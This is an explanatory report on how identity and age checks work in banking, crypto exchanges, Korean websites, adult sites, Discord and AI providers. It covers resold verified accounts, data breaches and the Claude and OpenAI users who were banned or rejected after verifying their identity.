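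But legal representatives can be hired too. Biometric Update's *Vietnam nears universal digital ID as biometric fraud controls tighten* reports that in 2026 police in Hung Yen province prosecuted five people for opening more than 100 company accounts and selling them to criminals in Cambodia. Banks have since extended face checks to payments by small firms and household businesses. Each extension has probably made fraud harder, but it has also required more honest customers to scan their faces because of other people's fraud.

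Vietnamese police arrested 14 people on suspicion of using AI to get past banks' face checks and launder about $38 million, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam police catch ring using biometric face spoof to launder $39M*. The case was the first of its kind in the country, according to *Banks, regulators tighten security as high-tech fraud escalates* (2025) in the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP.

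Others buy videos of real people's faces. The security expert Ngo Minh Hieu says in SGGP's *Experts warn against careless personal data sharing in surge of bank frauds* that students and people on low incomes sell their identity documents and a facial video for 500,000 to 1 million dong ($20 to $39) a set. Elsewhere, the same article gives a lower figure for what middlemen pay sellers, at most a few hundred thousand dong. Hieu thinks some videos also come from people who never agreed to sell them. Loan apps, especially those run by predatory lenders, require borrowers to submit an identity card and a verification video, and criminals can get the recordings through a hack or from the app's owner.

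Banks with stronger checks won't accept a recording, so criminals need a person available for every face check. Hieu describes groups that hire young people on low incomes, give them lodging and pay them a salary or a share of the profits. The recruits have to live on site and show their faces whenever a banking app requires it. Police describe criminals holding people captive for the same purpose. Neither Hieu nor the police give a number, and they may well be describing different groups.

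A face scan at every login was too much for the crypto seller whom angelilu interviewed, and it may also be too much for an AI reseller who earns a few dollars per account. But a gang that launders millions can find it worth paying for a dormitory. Repeat checks make fraud more expensive in both cases, though in Vietnam some of the burden may fall on the person in the dormitory.

Vietnamese officials have also proposed making it a crime to lend an account and raising the maximum fine to 200 million dong (about $7,800). That is at least 200 times what Hieu says a student gets for a set of documents and a video. A fine that large might deter people who hear about it in time, but it would ruin a factory worker who doesn't.

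### What a verified exchange account costs

Criminals who steal cryptocurrency eventually want ordinary money, and exchanges that convert it usually ask for identity documents. This creates a market in accounts that have already passed identity checks.

For *Anonymity for Sale*, researchers at the anti-corruption group Transparency International Russia posed as customers in 2023 and asked seven Russian-language sellers for an account at Wirex, a UK-registered company that moves money between cryptocurrency and bank accounts. Prices ranged from $30 for an account in a Ukrainian's name to $220 for one in a Czech's. Several sellers offered accounts in the names of Latvians and Estonians, and one advertised accounts in the names of Ukrainian refugees with residence permits in Germany, Poland and Italy. The group did not accuse Wirex of breaking the law.

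Sellers claimed that they used original documents and could ask the account holder for a new photo or video if the company wanted another check. One said that one of its account holders had gone to prison for eight years for robbery but was still available because he had a phone in his cell. A buyer who asked for 20 accounts could get five a day. At least for this company in 2023, repeat checks were an inconvenience that sellers had planned for.

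A Wirex account in a Ukrainian's name cost $30, while one in a Latvian's name cost $140. Part of the difference was the debit card, which Wirex didn't issue to users in Ukraine. Ukrainians' poverty and desperation may also have lowered the price. These prices don't show what the account holders earned, and none of the sellers told the researchers what they paid them.

When the researchers asked for comment, one seller replied that the account holders took part willingly and were paid. It said the service was for Russians and Belarusians, who couldn't open Wirex accounts themselves, and that its terms forbade criminal use. It also said it didn't know what buyers did with the accounts, so that ban offered little assurance. Still, some buyers probably are ordinary people shut out because of their nationality, like many of the Chinese programmers who pay for Claude through a reseller.

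Another group of customers was laundering ransomware proceeds. Eurojust's *Cryptocurrency money laundering site shut down thanks to coordinated investigation* (2026) describes a service that allegedly laundered more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025. On 10 June 2026 police arrested two alleged administrators in Georgia. Investigators found over 6,000 KYC records linked to the service's mule accounts, which its operators had opened at crypto exchanges with stolen or purchased identities. Many of the accounts led to Russian-speaking intermediaries the group had recruited to move money. Eurojust, the EU agency that helps national prosecutors work together, doesn't say how many of the identities were stolen.

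By a rough calculation, the price of an account would have mattered little to this service. The €336 million averages about €56,000 for each of the 6,000 identities. The operators charged commissions of 3 to 10%, or €1,680 to €5,600 per identity. Even at $220, the highest price Transparency International Russia heard, an account would have used up only a small part of the commission. The estimate is crude because police may not have found every account and some may have moved no money. But the checks would have had to make accounts many times more expensive to make the business unprofitable.

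AI resellers have much less margin than launderers to absorb the price of an identity, which can cost a quarter as much as the monthly subscription it unlocks. So checks could price out resellers even though they didn't price out launderers.

### Do rising prices show that checks work?

Defenders of identity checks sometimes argue that if criminals have to pay more for verified accounts, the checks must be making accounts harder to get. The best-known figures, from a list of dark-web prices published by the website Privacy Affairs, seem to support this. Protos' *Verified Kraken and Binance accounts going cheap on the dark web* (2023) compares two years of that list.

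| Item for sale | 2022 | 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified Kraken account | $260 | $1,170 | 4.5 times |
| Verified Binance account | $250 | $410 | 1.6 times |
| "Premium quality" malware | $1,800 | $4,500 | 2.5 times |

The table includes malware for comparison because no exchange checks anyone's identity before they buy it. Its price still more than doubled, so either something other than identity checks was raising prices on this list or the list was sampling different sellers. The price of Binance accounts rose less than the price of malware, so that increase needs no special explanation. The price of Kraken accounts rose more, which might reflect stricter checks. These are asking prices from one website, with no record of how many accounts people bought.

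A higher price for accounts could mean that a stricter check is working or that more people want to buy accounts, and sales figures would be needed to tell which. If the check makes accounts harder to supply, the price rises and sales fall. If demand grows, the price and sales both rise. A company that bars a whole country can cause the second effect without improving its checks, because some of its former customers start buying other people's accounts.

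Comparing firms in the same year removes the effect of general inflation, but their accounts also differ in how useful they are. In 2023 an account at Paxful, a crypto marketplace, cost $20 on the same list, while one at the German bank N26 cost $2,650. N26 may well have had stricter checks, but a criminal can also do far more with a bank account than with a basic account on a small marketplace, just as a Latvian's Wirex account was more useful than a Ukrainian's.

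Higher prices can also hurt the people whose identities are sold. A recruiter who can sell an account for $1,170 has more reason to pressure someone who hesitates. Account holders might also be paid more, but neither Privacy Affairs nor Transparency International Russia indicates what they earned.

The fall in fraud cases in Thailand and Vietnam is much better evidence that checks work than any price, because both central banks counted what they wanted to reduce. But both also had a reason to present their rules as a success, and neither had a similar country without the rule to compare itself with.

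### Who loses their bank account

A bank that identifies a mule usually closes the account and may leave a fraud marker that other firms can see. This is a nuisance for an organised gang, but it can leave the mule with nowhere to receive wages. In Experian's data, 15% of identified mules, around 11,000 people, no longer had an active current account. Some may have closed their accounts themselves or moved abroad, but Kingston and colleagues treat the loss of an account as a consequence of getting caught.

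Former money mules told Jeffreson and colleagues that closed accounts and fraud markers had made it harder to find work and housing. All nine interviewees said they hadn't known they were doing anything illegal, but it took 159 initial contacts to find them, and people who did know may have been less willing to talk. In the wider survey, 30% of those who had acted as mules reported no consequences, so the punishment is uneven as well as harsh.

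Closing mules' accounts can also be counterproductive. Professionals who work with mules told Jeffreson and colleagues that people were afraid to come forward because they might lose their accounts and didn't know whether the authorities would treat them as victims or criminals. A mule who becomes suspicious after one transfer could be the bank's best source on the recruiter, but under these rules it is often safer to keep quiet.

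Under Thailand's draft criteria from August 2026, once officials identify someone as the owner of a mule account, every bank would suspend all of that person's accounts and refuse to open new ones. Banks would also freeze high-risk accounts before any victim had complained. A government spokesperson acknowledged that this may affect innocent people, who can call a hotline to prove who they are. The rules would stop a mule caught by one bank from moving to another, but they would also make mistakes more harmful, because a wrongly listed person would be shut out of every bank.

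Well-meant warning signs can also flag innocent people. Transparency International Russia advises payment companies to watch for accounts that belong to refugees, or to citizens of one country, when the transactions take place somewhere else. This is sensible advice for the market the group investigated, but a Ukrainian refugee in Poland who sends money to her parents also fits the description.

People with weak identity documents may be turned away before any check can flag them. In Vietnam, foreigners and stateless people have to verify in person because they don't have the national electronic ID, according to ID Tech's *Vietnam to Restrict Corporate Bank Access Without Biometric Verification by 2025*. A foreigner can take a passport to the bank, but a stateless person with no recognised document may have nothing for the bank to compare with their face.

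In mid-2025 Vietnam had more than 200 million personal bank accounts, but only 113 million had a biometric match, and banks planned to begin deleting inactive accounts that September. The State Bank later announced that it had checked 120.9 million customer records and reached 100% of active accounts used for digital payments. Nearly 80 million accounts from the 2025 total are missing from that count. Most were probably dormant, duplicates or fakes. But an account whose owner couldn't pass the check can't be active for digital payments, so the coverage rate would be 100% however many people the rule had shut out.

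## What happened when websites and games demanded proof of identity?

Banks check identity because they handle other people's money. Some games and discussion forums have done it for other reasons, such as stopping players from opening several accounts or commenters from writing abuse. South Korea started 20 years ago and went further with these checks than most countries.

Koreans have a 13-digit resident registration number, which they give when they start a job, see a doctor or apply for a credit card. Sweeney and Yoo explain in *De-anonymizing South Korean Resident Registration Numbers Shared in Prescription Data* that the digits encode the holder's date of birth, sex and place of birth. Anyone who knows a person's number can impersonate them more easily. By 2006 Koreans also routinely typed their numbers into websites.

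### A million borrowed players

NCsoft, a South Korean games company, asked for this number from everyone who signed up for its online role-playing game Lineage. According to SC Magazine, the company wanted to stop people from creating multiple accounts. A government security agency had advised companies against the practice, and one of its managers, Chung Yeon-soo, said that in most cases companies didn't need the data.

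In early 2006 Koreans began to report that strangers were playing Lineage in their names. SC Media's *Korean online gamers victims of ID theft* put the number of victims at around 2,000. Their details had probably leaked from a shopping website, and the thieves seemed to want a free three-day trial of the game, which cost $31 a month. The police later estimated between 980,000 and 1.22 million victims. According to Techtaxi's *Company accused of taking no action to halt huge illegal registration* (2006), more than 175,000 people had confirmed to NCsoft that their number was used without their knowledge. Groups based in China had apparently used the accounts to collect virtual items and sell them to other players.

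NCsoft's rule resembles OpenAI's limit of one verification per person, and the groups in China got around it as some AI resellers do, by using other people's details. The shopping website would have leaked its customers' numbers even if NCsoft hadn't asked for them. But the check added to the harm, because without it the groups could have invented players instead of misusing those numbers in Lineage.

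The harm to each victim was small. SC Media reported no financial damage, and a legal official said the hackers couldn't be punished under Korean law because they hadn't taken money from users. The government responded with the i-PIN, a substitute number for use online. iTnews' *Korea guards against online ID theft* linked it directly to the wave of identity theft. But people had to apply for one, and six years later a name and resident number were still the most common way to verify someone online.

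### The real-name rule

In July 2007 South Korea began requiring identity checks for anyone who wanted to post on a large website. Supporters hoped to reduce libel, false rumours and abusive comments, which many people blamed for a series of celebrity suicides (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). The rule first covered portals with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153 in a year.

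Users could still post under a nickname, but they first had to prove who they were, usually by giving their name and resident number to a credit bureau that checked them for the website. The website had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if nobody deleted it.

The rule may have made people more polite. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, collected about two million posts from the politics forum of a large portal, where people wrote under nicknames. In the 60 days after the rule began, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.16% to 3.71%. In the same period a year earlier, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share stayed at about 4.7%.

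That is a drop of more than a quarter, and the comparisons make coincidence less likely. But this is only one forum, and 2007 was an election year, which may have changed who posted there. The telecommunications regulator's own research found no significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts after the rule. Both findings can be right, because it is easier to avoid swear words than to stop insulting politicians.

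According to a footnote in Cho and Kim's paper, most large Korean sites had already verified identity at sign-up before the rule, so existing members didn't have to do anything new and the companies learned nothing more about them. If the rule did reduce the swearing, it was probably because the publicity reminded people that the police could trace them.

### The theft of 35 million records

On 26 July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, the company behind the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Korea Times reported that the two sites had 35 million distinct users between them and that the regulator called the breach the country's biggest so far. The hackers took names, email addresses, phone numbers, passwords and resident numbers. The passwords and resident numbers were encrypted.

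Encryption may not have protected the resident numbers for long. Sweeney and Yoo later obtained 23,163 encrypted resident numbers from the prescription records of dead patients and decoded all of them. They could do this because the numbers follow a known pattern and end in a check digit that anyone can calculate. The encryption in those records only replaced digits with letters, and SK Communications may have used something much stronger. But a thief who has a person's name and date of birth already knows nearly half the digits of their resident number.

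Within months, hackers also stole data on 13 million players of Nexon's online game Maple Story. The stolen data also included resident numbers, according to International Business Times' *Data of 13 Million South Korean Online-Game Subscribers Hacked*.

A few weeks after the SK Communications theft, the government announced a plan to drop the real-name rule, but the Constitutional Court of Korea struck it down first. On 23 August 2012 all eight judges ruled it unconstitutional. They said it discouraged lawful comments by the great majority in order to restrain a few, exposed everybody's personal data to leaks, and didn't help the police identify a wrongdoer who used another person's name and number. In 2021 the court also struck down a separate rule for posts about candidates during election campaigns, in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns*.

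### How much of the harm did the rule cause?

In South Korea, the million or so victims of the Lineage identity theft lost control of their identity numbers before the 2007 real-name law existed, and a company's own policy created the demand for those numbers. Critics of identity checks often cite the country as proof that a real-name law leads to mass identity theft, but the dates don't fit that claim very well.

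How much the rule contributed to the 2011 theft is harder to judge. Inside Privacy argued at the time that the rule had made the breach worse, and Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) quoted a claim that it had turned Korean websites into prime targets for hackers. But if most large sites already collected resident numbers at sign-up, SK Communications would probably have held most of the 35 million numbers even without the rule. The regulator also didn't apply the rule to social networks and personal homepages, which it treated as private, so the rule may not have covered much of Cyworld.

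The rule required sites to keep identity records for as long as a post stayed up, and companies could not choose to stop collecting them. This probably added to what the hackers found, but nobody seems to have worked out by how much.

The rule itself caused some harms. Foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no resident number couldn't post on sites that verified people through the credit bureaus. People also seem to have commented less, at least at first. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy*, a study of the portal Daum, found a clear short-term fall in the number of comments.

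The companies' role is probably the more useful part of this history for AI providers. NCsoft and many other firms collected resident numbers because it suited them, against official advice, and the thefts harmed victims just as much as they would have if the law had required the firms to collect the numbers.

### Age checks in the United States

Governments have since returned to compulsory checks, this time mostly to keep children away from pornography. Beginning with Louisiana in January 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require pornography sites to verify that their visitors are adults, typically with a government ID or credit card details. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from nearly all of these states rather than verify their ages. The second and third largest sites ignored the laws.

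Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google searches to measure how the public reacted to state age-verification laws. For each state with a law, they combined data from states without one to estimate what would probably have happened otherwise. They registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis under many different assumptions. Three months after a law passed, searches for the main complying site were 51% lower than the estimate for the same state without the law, searches for the main non-complying site were 48.1% higher, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, were 23.6% higher.

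These percentages can't be added together because they have different starting points, and some measure searches while others measure visits. The VPN figure is especially hard to interpret. A separate analysis of search data by the Phoenix Center, a think tank, found that the increase in VPN searches lasted about 20 weeks. That could mean that people lost interest, or just that they had installed a VPN and had no reason to search again.

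Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, got around these problems with browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users. The panel company knows where each device is, so a VPN doesn't hide a user from the researchers. They compared how browsing changed in states where Pornhub shut down with how it changed over the same weeks in states where it hadn't. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites beforehand:

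- 50 hours were on sites that never complied, and the laws didn't affect them.
- 30 hours continued on the complying sites, almost certainly through VPNs.
- 10 hours moved from complying to non-complying sites.
- 10 hours stopped.

The laws therefore affected only half of the viewing, and about four-fifths of that half continued in some form. The panel did not record viewing in private browsing windows, and 87% of its devices were desktop computers. Most people watch pornography on their phones, where the exact split could well be different.

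Both studies mostly measure how people respond when a site blocks access, since Pornhub gave users in most of these states no way to verify their age. That is more like an AI provider blocking a country than asking for a passport. The studies also help explain why age checks haven't so far led to reports of recruiters paying villagers for the use of their faces. Someone whose usual site is blocked can visit another one for free or use a VPN, so there is little reason to pay for a stranger's identity. Chinese programmers who want Claude in particular have fewer easy substitutes.

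There is less evidence from elsewhere. Brown and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bursztyn and others in which teenagers report using VPNs to get around Australia's social media restrictions, but don't say how many did. More than half of popular adult sites in Britain still had no age check when researchers from the Polytechnic University of Milan looked, although enforcement there is stricter than in most of Europe.

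### Can one person's proof of age serve many?

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026) covers 154 of the most visited adult sites in Italy, Germany, France and the UK. Visitors from the UK met an age check on 69 of the sites, compared with 38 for visitors from France, seven for Germany and four for Italy. Fifteen outside companies ran most of the checks.

The team then passed the checks legitimately and tested whether somebody else could use the result.

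| What the team tried to share | Number tested | Number that could be shared |
|---|---|---|
| An age-verified account on an adult site, playing video in two places at once | 15 | 13 |
| A reusable proof of age held by a checking company | 5 | 3 |
| A passed check on a site that needs no account | 26 | 16 |

The first row makes the sites look a little worse than they are. The team left out ten sites that require a new age check at every visit, because sharing an account there is useless. If those ten count as resistant to sharing, 13 of 25 sites allowed it.

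Lavermicocca and colleagues warn that criminals could open accounts in bulk and sell access to people who can't or won't verify themselves. Their results show that resale is feasible, but they didn't look for sellers, so the study doesn't show whether it happens. The market may be small, since many sites require no verification.

If such a market does develop, sharing identities would make them very cheap. If a seller pays a stranger $50 to pass one check, roughly the price of a passed Claude check in Russia, and a hundred customers can use the same identity, it costs 50 cents per customer. SIM farms save money the same way when they reuse a phone number.

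An identity check does little to keep people out if its result is easy to share. But sharing also gives sellers less reason to recruit people to pass the check, since one person's face is enough for a hundred customers. If the site prevents sharing, the seller has to recruit a hundred people or give up. The seller's choice depends on how much customers will pay, which for pornography is probably not much.

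Some companies also accepted forgeries. Eight of the 15 checking companies offered document checks, and four of those eight accepted identity documents that the researchers had made obviously fake. Someone could therefore pass these companies' checks without stealing a passport, while honest customers still send in their real documents.

One verification company prevented users from sharing their proof by scanning the user's face again at login and comparing it with the first scan. The researchers note that this seems to require the company to keep data from the first scan. Making a proof harder to share can therefore mean storing more information about the user.

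### Accounts that people buy for their audience

Lavermicocca and colleagues only modelled resale, but sellers openly offer TikTok accounts. Mantzarlis (2026) counted more than 2,000 on offer in a single WhatsApp group over the five months to 27 January, at prices from 95 cents to $235, for *How much does a TikTok account cost?* on the news site Indicator. Most came from Brazil and the United States, and others from Egypt and several European countries. TikTok's terms forbid the trade.

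According to Mantzarlis, the main attraction of the accounts, which sellers call "pre-heated", is that they are ready to earn money through TikTok's shop or its payments to popular creators. Passing a phone check can't explain a price of $235, since a phone code for most platforms costs a dollar or less. Some of the accounts had gained followers with posts about health, politics or religion, and Mantzarlis points out that a buyer could equally use them for scams or influence operations.

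The group's listings don't show how many accounts were sold, but they suggest that a tougher identity check at sign-up would miss much of this trade. The person who opened the account may be genuine and may have spent months building an audience before selling it. Followers are most at risk, because they may be getting health advice from someone other than the person they chose to trust.

### The ID photos that Discord's contractor held

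Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, uses age checks in several countries. On 3 October 2025 it announced that hackers had broken into a service it used for customer support. Discord later named the contractor as 5CA and said that about 70,000 users might have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The hackers claimed to have more, but a spokesperson told The Record that their numbers were incorrect and part of an extortion attempt. SecurityWeek reported that the hackers also obtained names, email addresses, billing information, IP addresses and messages to support teams.

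The contractor had the ID photos because it used them to review age-related appeals. Many of those 70,000 people were presumably adults whom Discord had treated as children and who sent a passport or driving licence to prove their age. That doesn't explain why the contractor still had the photos after a reviewer had made a decision. Even a company that handles its main age check carefully can end up with a second, less carefully handled store of documents from people who fail it.

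Discord contacted the people affected and said it was working with police and data protection authorities. In February, Fortune (2026) reported new trouble over Discord's age checks, this time involving Persona, which also runs Claude's checks.

Discord then changed its approach. Washenko (2026), in *Discord rolls out its revised age verification policy*, reported in September that users whom the company can't automatically confirm as adults would get several privacy-focused options. Discord says more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age, because it can estimate their age group from signals such as the account's age and the kinds of communities they have joined. If so, Discord will hold far fewer documents that a hacker could steal, but it will analyse the behaviour of all users, including those who would rather show an ID once.

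A month later, Florida's attorney general sued Discord, accusing it of negligence and deceptive practices over its child safety claims and age verification (McConvey, 2026, *Florida Attorney General sues Discord, claims messaging site is ‘public nuisance’*). Discord has now faced complaints that it collects too much proof of age and that it doesn't do enough to protect children.

### Who paid

Firms that complied lost customers to firms that didn't. In states where Pornhub shut down, time spent on the site fell by 54%, and almost all of the viewing that moved elsewhere went to the two largest sites that had ignored the law. South Korea's Constitutional Court found that the country's real-name rule had similarly driven users to overseas websites some years earlier. Korean sites could not avoid the rule the way YouTube did in 2009. YouTube, which had an office in Korea, switched off uploads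 for its Korea setting, according to Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023).

Most people whose records leaked got no compensation. In 2013 a Seoul court ordered SK Communications to pay 200,000 won (about $185) to each of 2,737 victims who had sued (Dissent, 2013, *Korean Court Orders SK Communications to Pay Damages to ID Theft Victims*). That came to about $500,000 before any appeal. Paying the same amount to all 35 million people affected would have cost around $6.5 billion. A company that expects to compensate fewer than one in 12,000 of the people it exposes has little financial reason to collect less data.

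Adults lost privacy or access in different ways. In most of the US states with age laws, an adult willing to show an ID still couldn't use Pornhub without a VPN. Adults who verified elsewhere, or appealed to Discord, had to trust companies they had often never heard of. In South Korea, some people stopped commenting, and foreigners without a resident number never had the choice to verify.

Researchers know least about children, the group the age laws are meant to protect. Brown and colleagues had no data on anyone under 18, so they looked for indirect signs. Viewing fell less among 18- to 24-year-olds than among people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of the younger group used VPNs. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws reduced their viewing less than their parents'. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in households without, which suggests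 the opposite. Brown and colleagues call the evidence on minors inconclusive.

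## Which honest users are refused, banned or exposed?

Some people fail an identity check, or lose their account soon after it, even though the passport and the face are their own. Many more pass, but they have to leave a copy of their passport with a company they may never have heard of.

### Banned after showing a Russian passport

In October 2026, Claude users with Russian passports complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had closed their accounts right after they uploaded their documents. In the best-described case, Meduza reports that the subscriber was a Russian citizen in New Zealand on a four-year visa who used Claude for work and personal projects. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before it closed his account.

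People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described much the same experience. One user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed the finding. The letter didn't specify the signals or which part of the policy he had broken. Tech Times UK notes that nobody has authenticated it. Another user could still export his chats, but his appeal failed.

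Anthropic's published rules don't exclude anyone for their citizenship, and the company had not commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them.

Some of these users may have broken a rule without realizing it. When the checks began, Anthropic's help page listed four reasons the company might ban someone after verification: repeated violations of the usage policy, breaches of the terms of service, being under 18, and creating the account from an unsupported location. A Russian who signed up at home and later moved to Tbilisi could be banned for the last reason, even though she now lives in a supported country. A later version of the page no longer mentions location.

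Anthropic may also have had some doubt about these users before it saw their passports. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic's spokesperson said in June that the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. The October checks may have worked the same way, but the help page also mentions routine checks.

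Another possibility is that Anthropic treats a passport as evidence of where someone lives. Meduza writes that the bans also affected people who live outside Russia but have no residence permit elsewhere. If that is the reason, the man in New Zealand could presumably have shown his visa if anyone had asked for it.

Chinese passport holders had mixed results, which makes a simple nationality ban less likely. China, like Russia, is an unsupported region, yet some users say they verified with Chinese passports and kept their accounts. EconoTimes reports that a review accepted another subscriber's Chinese passport, but Anthropic later revoked his access. Meduza mentions no Russian who passed. That could mean Anthropic treats the two passports differently, or just that Russians who kept their accounts didn't post about it.

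OpenAI is more open about the role of nationality. Its verification requires an ID from a supported country, which rules out some passports. But OpenAI also accepts residence permits and employment authorisation cards, which would help many emigrants, and people who fail keep the access they already had. An emigrant therefore risks little by trying, whereas some Claude users say they lost a paid account by doing what Anthropic asked.

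### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. These totals cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bans followed an identity check.

Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost accounts, quotes the company's figure of 1.45 million for the second half. The number of bans had never been near that level before. Anthropic's own report gives the appeal figures for that period.

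| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

In the last row, Anthropic reversed about one in ten of the bans that were appealed, but only three or four bans in every 100 were appealed, so the error rate for all bans could be quite different. If the 42,000 reversals were the only mistakes, it would be 0.37%. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often as the others, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts.

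The true figure is probably well below 1.2 million, because people who open accounts in bulk rarely have a reason to appeal. They expect to lose accounts and have others ready, while an honest subscriber may have a year's work in the account Anthropic closed. Anthropic doesn't publish how many accounts are opened in bulk, but the reseller network it described in February had more than 20,000 accounts at once.

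Suppose that 10 million of the 11.4 million accounts were bulk registrations, all correctly banned, and that the other 1.4 million belonged to individuals. If 10.6% of those individuals were innocent, whether or not they appealed, about 148,000 bans would be wrongful, or 1.3% of the total. About 106,000 of those people would never have got their accounts back. The 10 million is invented, and a different guess would change these figures a lot.

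Reviewers may also reject an honest user's appeal, which makes the ban look correct in the statistics, or accept a false one. Huxiu's *Claude封号简史* (2026) describes an appeal letter template, shared on a Chinese forum in 2024, in which the writer poses as an American on a business trip to China. One user reported recovering an old account with it. Anthropic would have counted that as a reversal, although the ban may have been right under its rules.

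Sometimes a provider is right to ban a user but gives the wrong reason. Huxiu describes a user in China who had used Claude for over a year and expected to lose his account because of where he lived. Anthropic instead banned him for supposedly being under 18, which he found much harder to accept.

The share of successful appeals tripled between the two half-years. It had also been low in late 2024, at 4.2% (1,500 reversals from 36,000 appeals; Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned eight times as many accounts, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. The option of proving one's identity in an appeal can't explain much of the rise, because the privacy policy that introduced it took effect on 8 July, after the period ended.

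Anthropic has published a false-alarm rate for one of its newer detection systems, which looks for attempts to copy Claude through distillation. Huxiu reports that the rate is below 0.1% for requests of a particular kind. At that rate, a programmer whose software sends 2,000 such requests a day could set off up to two false alarms daily. Whether she would lose her account depends on how Anthropic combines the alarms. The company says it may limit or ban accounts that keep trying to extract the model's reasoning.

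### When the check itself fails

A blurry photo, an expired document or a technical fault can make a user fail a check. Anthropic allows several attempts, says that better lighting or a different ID solves most problems, and offers a help form to people who run out of tries. OpenAI is stricter, stating on its help page that nobody can manually override a result and that further details about a decision are not available. A user may get another try, depending on what the notice says.

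OpenAI's limit of one verification per person also affects people with a legitimate need to verify two accounts. One user in the OpenAI forum thread *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken* had verified a personal account and then couldn't verify a business account, which needed the newest models more. OpenAI's support staff suggested using another ID or waiting 90 days. Waiting may not help under the current rule, so a person in the same position today may have to find a colleague to verify the business.

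Other people in the thread had more ordinary problems. One had a broken phone camera, ran out of time, and then couldn't get a new link. Another got the same error message on all ten attempts. OpenAI's staff explained that this message can appear when an organisation has triggered an "integrity flag", even if the ID is valid, so a user could keep retaking the photo without learning that it wasn't the problem. People visit such threads because something has gone wrong, so the posts don't show how often checks fail.

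One user blamed failed verification on 12 years of normal ageing since the ID photo. OpenAI's staff replied that the organisation had already gained approval, so it is unclear whether ageing had caused the earlier failures. Ageing could easily cause them, because face-matching software scores how similar two faces are and the company chooses the minimum score. A higher minimum stops more lookalikes but also rejects more people whose faces have changed, or whose faces the software is worse at comparing.

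Extra attempts don't help everyone equally. If a quarter of attempts fail because of bad lighting or an unsteady hand, only about 1.6% of people will fail three times in a row. But if the cause is an old ID photo, the third attempt will probably fail too, and the option to use a second document helps only people who have one.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's help page gives a failure rate, overall or by skin tone, age or sex, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies' checks reject some groups more than others. Persona's count of 27 million fraudulent selfies doesn't help, because it includes any honest person's selfie that the software wrongly rejected.

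ChatGPT also gives a restricted version to adults it wrongly classifies as under 18, until they confirm their age by giving Persona a selfie or, in some cases, ID. According to OpenAI, it estimates age from signals such as the age of the account, the usual times of use and the user's stated age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many of the affected adults minded the demand for personal details more than the inconvenience.

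### People with no document to show

The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity. The figure was 850 million in 2021. The estimate comes from nationally representative surveys and is probably the best available, but it doesn't measure how many people AI companies shut out.

So far, probably few people have lost access to an AI model because they had no ID at all. About 800 million people lack legal identity, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*, but many of them are children whose births nobody registered, and Claude is only for adults. Many of the adults probably have no reliable internet connection, and Anthropic doesn't ask everybody for a document. The number of people losing access would grow if providers checked everyone, and women would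 be hit harder because they are disproportionately likely to have no ID, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026).

A larger group at present may be people with the wrong kind of ID. Anthropic and OpenAI both reject expired documents, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs on a phone. This excludes exiles who can't safely renew a passport at their embassy, and people with no other photo ID whose passport is away for a visa application. Rejecting digital IDs also disadvantages people who would rather not show a plastic card, which is easier for a recruiter to photograph and resell.

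### Who keeps the passport and the selfie

According to the Miami Herald, a Claude identity check can include a scan of the user's face geometry in addition to the document and the selfie. Face geometry is a set of measurements that software can use to recognise the same face in another picture. Illinois law protects it as biometric data.

Persona holds the images, but Anthropic is the "data controller", which decides how Persona may use them and how long to keep them. When the checks began, the help page said that Persona would delete the data in line with Anthropic's limits. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that the page didn't specify those limits. The later version still gives no number of days. It also says that "fraud prevention partners" may handle verification data, but names only Persona.

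OpenAI is more specific about how it handles data from age checks than from organisation verification. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that Persona deletes an ID or selfie within seven days of an age check and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. The help page for organisations contains no such promise. *We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, claims that Persona keeps developers' documents indefinitely and that OpenAI can retrieve them. Nobody has confirmed either claim, but OpenAI could settle the first by publishing a deletion date.

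How long a company keeps verification data affects how much thieves can steal, as when they took ID photos from Discord's contractor. It also affects how much governments can get. Anthropic says it will share verification data with outsiders only when it has to respond to a valid legal process.

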